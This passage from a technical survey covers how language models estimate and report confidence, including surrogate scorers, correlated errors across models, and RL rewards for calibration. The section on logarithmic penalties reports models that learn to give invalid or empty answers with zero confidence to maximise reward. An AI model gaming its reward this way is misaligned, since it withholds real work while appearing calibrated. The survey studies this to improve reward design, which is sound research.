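| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
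| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparing pairs clearly beat asking for a number once. Its advantage over sampling is less certain, because it did better for four of the five models by coverage AUC but for only two by AUROC. Sampling can change a model's final answers, and coverage AUC depends on their accuracy, so part of the advantage for GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably comes from more accurate answers rather than better confidence scores.

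Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice lowered coverage AUC slightly, from 0.872 with Elo ratings to 0.868. Sometimes the model invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Hiding the answers and asking which question was harder lowered coverage AUC to 0.819, only about two points below the score from GPT-4o's stated confidence. The model could therefore judge difficulty fairly well from the questions alone.

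#### What these scores still need

The last step rescales the ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the example, if question 1 beats question 3, the ratings are 1296, 800 and 904, and the scores become 1, 0 and 0.21. These scores would be the same whether all three answers were right or all three were wrong, so there is no reason to expect them to be calibrated. The study does not report ECE.

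Recalibration could turn these scores into probabilities by fitting a function such as Platt scaling on questions with known answers. A developer would compare each new question with a fixed set of reference questions to keep the scores comparable. Otherwise, the same answer could score high among hard questions and low among easy ones.

### Surrogates that read the answer

More recent studies have moved away from using the surrogate's confidence in its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. In their illustration, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.05, the perplexity of a one-token answer would be 1/0.05, or 20, a high value that would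 indicate a likely error.

They tested pairs drawn from seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters each. On MMLU, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the first model's probabilities. On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's entropy scored higher, 0.779 against 0.750.

Checking did worse than guessing for one pair of models. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.847. Gorbett and Jana think that checking fails when the models have similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly the same accuracy. In every pair, the checking model was at least as accurate as the answering model, so the results don't show whether checking works when the checking model is much weaker, as Llama 2 was compared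 with GPT-4.

A simpler method is to have the second model answer the question too and check whether the answers match. On grade-school math, this had an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.623 for perplexity, in pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. It takes more compute because the second model has to write out a solution. It also suits cases where the second model is so much more accurate that a surrogate is hardly needed. Qwen 7B solved 90% of these problems and the smallest Llama model 37%, so a user who can run Qwen should use its answers instead.

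#### Tool calls and code

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, applied surrogates to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or writing code. They tested five recent models, which they don't name, and mostly used open surrogates with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The surrogate reads the proposed action and scores it in one of several ways. It can judge the whole action, in which case the score is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the action is correct. It can also score the values that the agent filled in, by comparing their probability with and without the user's request:

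Score of a value = log P(value | everything) − log P(value | everything except the request)

Suppose an agent is booking a flight. If the surrogate gives "economy" a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.8 without it, the score is only 0.12, because "economy" is a likely value for any booking. If it gives "Oslo" 0.9 with the request and 0.001 without it, the score is 6.8, which indicates that the request called for Oslo.

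The gains over stated confidence varied greatly. Across five datasets, the yes-or-no judgement improved AUROC by only 0.022 on average. For tool calls by three of the models, the value score improved AUROC by 0.07 to 0.28. On 139 hard programming problems, a larger surrogate had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence.

Surrogates have a clearer advantage over repeated sampling when an agent's calls hardly vary. Two of the models produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeated attempts, so agreement between attempts had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. The surrogate's was 0.72 to 0.77. For models whose calls varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the surrogate had no clear advantage.

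Zhao, Pandey and Misra also ran a test that supports the 2023 finding about stated confidence. They had Qwen3 32B judge the same actions twice, once by writing a number from 0 to 100 and once by giving a yes-or-no verdict, whose probability they used as the score. Using the probability raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how they obtained the score.

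A high score from a surrogate can indicate an error, because the surrogate may assign a higher probability to a common default value than to the unusual one the user asked for. Zhao, Pandey and Misra therefore use labelled examples from each kind of task to decide whether high scores indicate correct answers or errors. Even ranking answers by a surrogate's scores may require some labelled examples, which makes the method less convenient.

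### Training the surrogate on past results

A developer who has to collect known answers anyway to fix the direction of a score can also use them to train a model to predict correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether other models' answers were right. The training data came from eight models' responses to MMLU questions, and each example included the question, the response, the model's name and whether the response was correct.

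The trained surrogate was good at both ranking and calibration. For answers from Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, it had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True). The surrogate also worked for models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, both better than those of a predictor trained only on Phi-3-mini's answers.

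As with the corrections in the previous section, its ranking of answers carried over to new kinds of questions, but its calibration did not. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE rose to 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 labelled answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the surrogate predicted correctness about seven percentage points more accurately when given the question and the option a model had chosen than when given the question alone. Adding the full response improved accuracy further. The 2023 method used only the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, so it probably left a good deal of information unused.

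Simpler models can also learn from past results. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on existing confidence scores and on whether the language model had answered similar questions correctly. The classifiers consistently did better than the original scores. Mbacke and colleagues point out that developers should test any confidence score on labelled questions before relying on it, so the data to train such a classifier should already exist.

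### When both models make the same mistake

A surrogate can help or mislead when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. If a question is hard for both, the surrogate's low confidence is a useful warning. But if both have learned the same falsehood, the surrogate will be confident too, which makes the error look more trustworthy. The correlation between the two models' correctness, such as the 0.39 for GPT-4 and Llama 2, can't distinguish these cases.

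Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the agreement. Shared difficulty alone doesn't explain it, because difficulty would spread the errors more evenly. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

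*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Two models can choose the same wrong option without both being confident in it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied confident errors on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the question runs, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 sampled answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller exploratory check against three Claude models, confident errors recurred across the two companies' models more often than expected by chance, though the evidence for shared wrong answers was clear only for the two smaller Claude models.

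Taking the surrogate from a different company helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and applied the formula used above for GPT-4 and Llama 2 to errors instead of right answers. If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept is 0.0625 + 0.36 × 0.1875, or 13.0%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share only to 11.1%, because it would be 6.25% even if the errors were independent.

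Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same family and from different families, using one kind of probe on the models' activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as their family, so a developer choosing a surrogate should look for an accurate one before an unrelated one.

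## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

A developer who controls a model's training can teach the model to state its confidence accurately, without using a surrogate. Most methods change the reward for the model's answers, because the usual reward does not depend on confidence.

### What happens when only correct answers earn a reward

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to each question, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

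In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems. (They are a different team from the Ma and colleagues who recalibrated answer-token scores.) The model's average confidence, apparently measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly all the scores ended up close to 1.

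Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from the reward. The expected reward on a question is the total probability the model gives to right responses, so a model can reach the maximum of 1 by putting all its probability on a single right response. They state that every optimum has this form, but their detailed proof allows others. A model that split its probability evenly among three correct solutions would also have an expected reward of 1.

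A model that was always right would be calibrated if it always reported a confidence of 1. But according to Ma and colleagues, extreme probabilities carry over to new, similar questions, where the response given a high probability may be wrong.

The reward also encourages extreme probabilities when the model can't reliably identify the right answer. Suppose the more likely of two answers is right 60% of the time on some group of questions. If the model gives that answer probability c, its expected reward is 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), or 0.4 + 0.2c, which is highest at c = 1. The text-prediction loss, as shown earlier, is lowest at c = 0.6.

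When a model is trained only on whether its answers are correct, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward and can become less informative even as ECE improves. On five math tests, this training improved the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, closer to the model's high stated confidence. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which means the model's confidence became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

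### A reward that includes confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

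p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model still gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be right. If it can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, reporting those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the better answer gives only 0.20.

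#### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

Not every proper scoring rule preserves the incentive to answer correctly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). The best report is still q = p, but the expected reward is then:

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, a model that has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3) and honestly reports that confidence has an expected reward of −0.31. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0, which earns 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than this only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

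Damani and colleagues prove the general condition that, at an honest confidence of p, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. With squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. With a logarithmic penalty, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward is large enough.

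They tested this with a guessing game. Five options have hidden probabilities, and the model sees up to five random draws before predicting the next one and stating its confidence. It may also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples with each penalty:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared error | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |

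With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but gave no useful answers. With squared error, it continued to make real guesses. Its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.226 that a constant confidence of 0.344 would get, but a few draws give little information for telling good guesses from bad ones.

A logarithmic penalty doesn't always cause this collapse. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the 62.1% and 0.03 that the squared-error version reached. Rewarding only calibration did cause a collapse there. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and got none right.

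#### Results on language tasks

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained one set of Qwen2.5-7B models on HotpotQA and another on math. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the HotpotQA training questions, so that low confidence would often be appropriate. They also compared RLCR with a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

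| Training | Same domain: accuracy | Same domain: AUROC | Same domain: ECE | Other domains: accuracy | Other domains: AUROC | Other domains: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
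| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Math: none | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Math: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Math: correctness, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Math: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR improved calibration and ranking compared with rewarding correctness alone, and accuracy in the training domain fell by less than one percentage point. The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. The classifier ranked math answers better than RLCR did but transferred less well to other subjects.

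RLCR's calibration also got much worse outside its training domain, where its ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 was too high to read the scores as probabilities. On other tasks, the model's confidence in conflicting answers to the same question often added up to more than 1.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method answered about 90% of questions correctly, the model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%.

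The reward seems to matter more for calibration than the written analysis does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Whether accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions

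Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. They prove that training for accuracy and training for calibration would change the model in partly opposite directions.

The proof assumes that the model's average confidence on a question is higher than its accuracy, and that among its possible responses, the more confident ones are more often right. Training for accuracy then makes confident responses more likely, which raises the average confidence when it is already too high. Training for calibration makes less confident responses more likely, but these are more often wrong.

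This result also depends on Ma and colleagues treating accuracy as fixed when they compute the calibration direction, although training for accuracy changes it. Suppose a model's right responses to a question have an average confidence of 0.95 and its wrong ones 0.85. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises average confidence by 1 point and accuracy by 10, so overconfidence falls by 9 points. When accuracy is allowed to change, training for it therefore reduces overconfidence on that question. Such a shift can never raise confidence by more than accuracy, because every confidence score lies between 0 and 1.

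The proof also doesn't describe RLCR well, because RLCR compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. Being right instead of wrong adds 1.8 to the reward at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1, compared with 1 under the usual reward. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, RLCR therefore gives it little incentive to get better at them. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the usual reward. If RLCR reduces accuracy, it most likely does so on hard problems.

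#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, uses separate rewards for different parts of a response. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the group's accuracy and the individual response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one.

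These targets average 0.75, which matches the group's accuracy, but absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones minimizes its average error by always reporting 0.875, because that is the target for most of the responses. The paper's proof that the method leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward that Ma and colleagues used.

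The method still worked well in the experiments. The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over five math tests when it had to state its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The untrained model had an ECE of 0.435, which DCPO reduced to 0.128. RLCR also achieved most of this reduction, so the main benefit of separate rewards in this test was higher accuracy. DCPO also improved how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math competition for high-school students, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR and 0.556 for training on correctness alone.

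#### The evidence on accuracy

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR barely reduced accuracy in the training domain, while Ma and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by about four points compared with a model trained on correctness alone, which scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. Three studies from September and October 2026 made the same comparison while testing their own methods: Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; Lee and Lee, in *RL-ARC*; and He, He and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

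| Study | Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% |
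| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B reasoning model, math | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mixed | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, mixed | 64.0% | 64.2% |

The results of the first two studies conflict less than they seem to. On MATH-500, which both used, Ma and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy, with scores of 90.4% and 90.2%. Most of their loss came from harder tests, such as the 2024 AIME, where accuracy fell from 42.5% to 32.8%. This pattern is consistent with RLCR's weak incentive at low confidence, but the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so it is weak evidence.

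Wang and colleagues used the same model and training problems, included three years of AIME problems in their tests, and found RLCR slightly more accurate than training on correctness alone. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the details of training and isn't an unavoidable result of rewarding calibration, though it can still be large, as it was for the Llama model. The proof by Damani and colleagues concerns the best possible behaviour under the reward and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

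Wang and colleagues also independently compared RLCR and DCPO. On math, DCPO had a better ECE (0.122 against 0.145) but a worse AUROC (0.782 against 0.824) and slightly lower accuracy (64.7% against 65.3%). The advantage of separate rewards was therefore much smaller than in the original study.

### Learning from every possible confidence value

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this limit by using ordinary fine-tuning. After the model answers a question, they read the probability πᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. They then train it to reduce:

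Loss = Σ πᵢ × (y − i/100)²

If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.64. The model can reduce this loss by moving probability from either number to any lower one, including one it would almost never write. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The model can't lower the loss by answering badly, because it has already given its answer.

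ConfTuner improved both calibration and ranking. The table shows averages over five datasets, which include HotpotQA, the source of the training questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Training with ConfTuner used only 2,000 questions with one answer each. Qwen remained badly calibrated after training. Li and colleagues also used ConfTuner to train Llama as a surrogate that scores confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's scores had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

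### Correcting habitual confidence values

Wang and colleagues examined what happens when a model starts reinforcement learning with strong habits. Three recent open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The researchers prove that the push on a confidence value during training is proportional to how often the model writes it:

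Push on value i = πᵢ × (expected reward of value i − average expected reward)

If a model writes "0.3" once in 1,000 responses, training pushes it toward that value with a strength of at most 0.001, even if 0.3 would be the ideal report. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model only shifted between a few habitual values and did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their conclusion is too strong for RLCR in general, because in their own math tests the RLCR-trained model had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model.

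Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, much as in DCPO. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the training data covers the full range of confidence. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

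CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, including RLCR and DCPO, and average accuracy rose by more than one percentage point. The fine-tuning was less successful without reinforcement learning afterward. Outside math, it improved calibration, cutting ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but made ranking worse, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

### Using confidence in the reasoning

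Lee and Lee have the model state two confidence scores, one for its reasoning (r) and one for its answer (q). Their method, RL-ARC, starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty:

- If the answer is right, the penalty is a weight times (q − r)², which discourages high confidence in an answer reached by doubtful reasoning.
- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is a second weight times r², which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

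With these additions, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer's confidence. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 0.54. The method encourages slight underconfidence, which helps when the model would otherwise be overconfident and may explain part of the method's lower ECE.

The table shows how RL-ARC and CalibSFT changed the results of plain RLCR. The two studies used different tests, so the table compares results only within each study.

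| Method and model | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other domains: ECE | Other domains: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT, Qwen3-8B | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| RL-ARC, Llama 8B | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

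RL-ARC improved calibration in every case but clearly improved ranking only for Qwen3-8B. It also raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7%, recovering much of what the model had lost under RLCR.

### Letting the user set the required confidence

He and colleagues train a model to act on its confidence without stating it. The prompt specifies a target t, such as 0.9, and the model should answer only if it is at least that likely to be right. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which is −9 for a target of 0.9. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

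p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer exactly when it meets the target. An earlier attempt with this reward failed because the model behaved the same way regardless of the target.

He and colleagues traced the failure to a standard step in training, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses in a group are right and four are wrong. With a target of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a target of 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After this step, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that errors are penalized more at the higher target.

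RLEC leaves out the division. The large penalties at high targets then make training unstable, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. This shrinks the penalties without changing when the model should answer.

RLEC made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model respond to the target. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

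RLEC and RLCR are closely related. Suppose a system answers whenever RLCR's stated confidence q is at least t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Adding up the scores over every target from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives:

2 × ∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

This is exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR in effect trains a model for every possible target at once.

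With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 0.001 over all questions, compared with 0.025 for RLCR. When each of the eight tests counted equally, the shortfalls rose to 0.083 for RLEC and 0.092 for RLCR, mainly because both models did badly on obscure facts. The RLEC model also responded to changes of 0.01 in the requested accuracy, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. RLEC improved calibration in the sense that the model's accuracy came closer to what the user requested. The two methods ranked answers about equally well, since they made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions.

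## Whether calibration shows that a model knows what it does not know

Xie and colleagues write that calibration methods help a model recognise the limits of its knowledge. Several of the methods described so far do bring a model's confidence scores close to its accuracy, but going from there to "the model knows what it doesn't know" takes an argument with four premises:

1. The scores are calibrated on a test set.
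2. The scores vary in a way that separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. That information comes from the model's own state, such as whether it has learned the fact in question.
4. The scores remain reliable on new questions.

The third premise is the easiest to overlook. An experienced teacher can often predict which exam questions a student will get wrong, but this may only show that the teacher knows which questions are hard. A model's confidence score could likewise reflect how hard a question is rather than whether the model knows the answer.

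### How well calibrated recent models are

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 recent commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning and a quarter tested calculation. Another quarter asked for exact words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose an option and stated the probability that its answer was right, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

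The table shows ten of the models and the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The fourth column gives the Brier score divided by the base-rate variance, as Ferrer and Ramos suggest, so a value of 1 means the confidence scores were no better than giving every answer the same score.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier | Brier ÷ base-rate variance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
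| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.56 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.72 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.65 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.78 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.89 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.87 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 1.00 | 0.198 |
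| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.95 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 1.03 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 1.48 | 0.344 |

The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but higher accuracy can also lower the score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often and its confidence was less informative. The paper reports that the larger model in each family had a lower Brier score than the smaller one of the same generation. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a worse ECE than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly worse ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so part of the larger models' advantage in Brier score came from higher accuracy.

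Five models had worse Brier scores than the paper's baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence. A model that was right half the time and always reported 50% would also do worse than this baseline, with a Brier score of 0.25, even though it would be perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as the guesser. By the fourth column, two of the five models did better than they would have by always reporting their own accuracy, one did about the same, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

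On the unknowable questions, models only had to notice that they were guessing, without working out their chances of being right, because the prompt told them to use 25 when guessing among the four options. They tended to give 25%, which would be right for a pure guess. But the better models guessed right far more than a quarter of the time, presumably because some options were more plausible than others, so they were underconfident.

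Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since then, but developers no longer report calibration for major releases, as Hu and colleagues also found.

#### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

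Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It can arise even when scores are calibrated overall, as in the earlier example of capitals and birthdays.

To test whether models respond to difficulty they can see, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval. A model is told someone's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at which that person will die, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability for a predicted age g and a margin of r years:

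P(within r years) = Σ P(survives to age i) × P(dies at age i, having reached it), for i from g − r to g + r

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, at 80.5% compared with 92.0%. The prompt stated the margin, but the models didn't adjust their confidence enough for it.

Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48. But LifeEval mainly tests aleatoric uncertainty, since nobody can know when a particular person will die. A model can estimate such probabilities well without being able to tell which facts it has learned.

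The study also left out some relevant evidence. It excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because the preregistered plan had no rule for scoring them. It also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

The first premise therefore holds for some models on some tests. The better recent models are reasonably well calibrated on average, but their confidence often falls too little as questions get harder.

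### Scores that depend only on the question

A constant score can satisfy the first premise but not the second. Claude Opus 4.6 satisfies both reasonably well, since its stated confidence on ConfidenceBench covered the full range and was clearly related to accuracy. But a score can satisfy both premises even if it does not depend on the answer.

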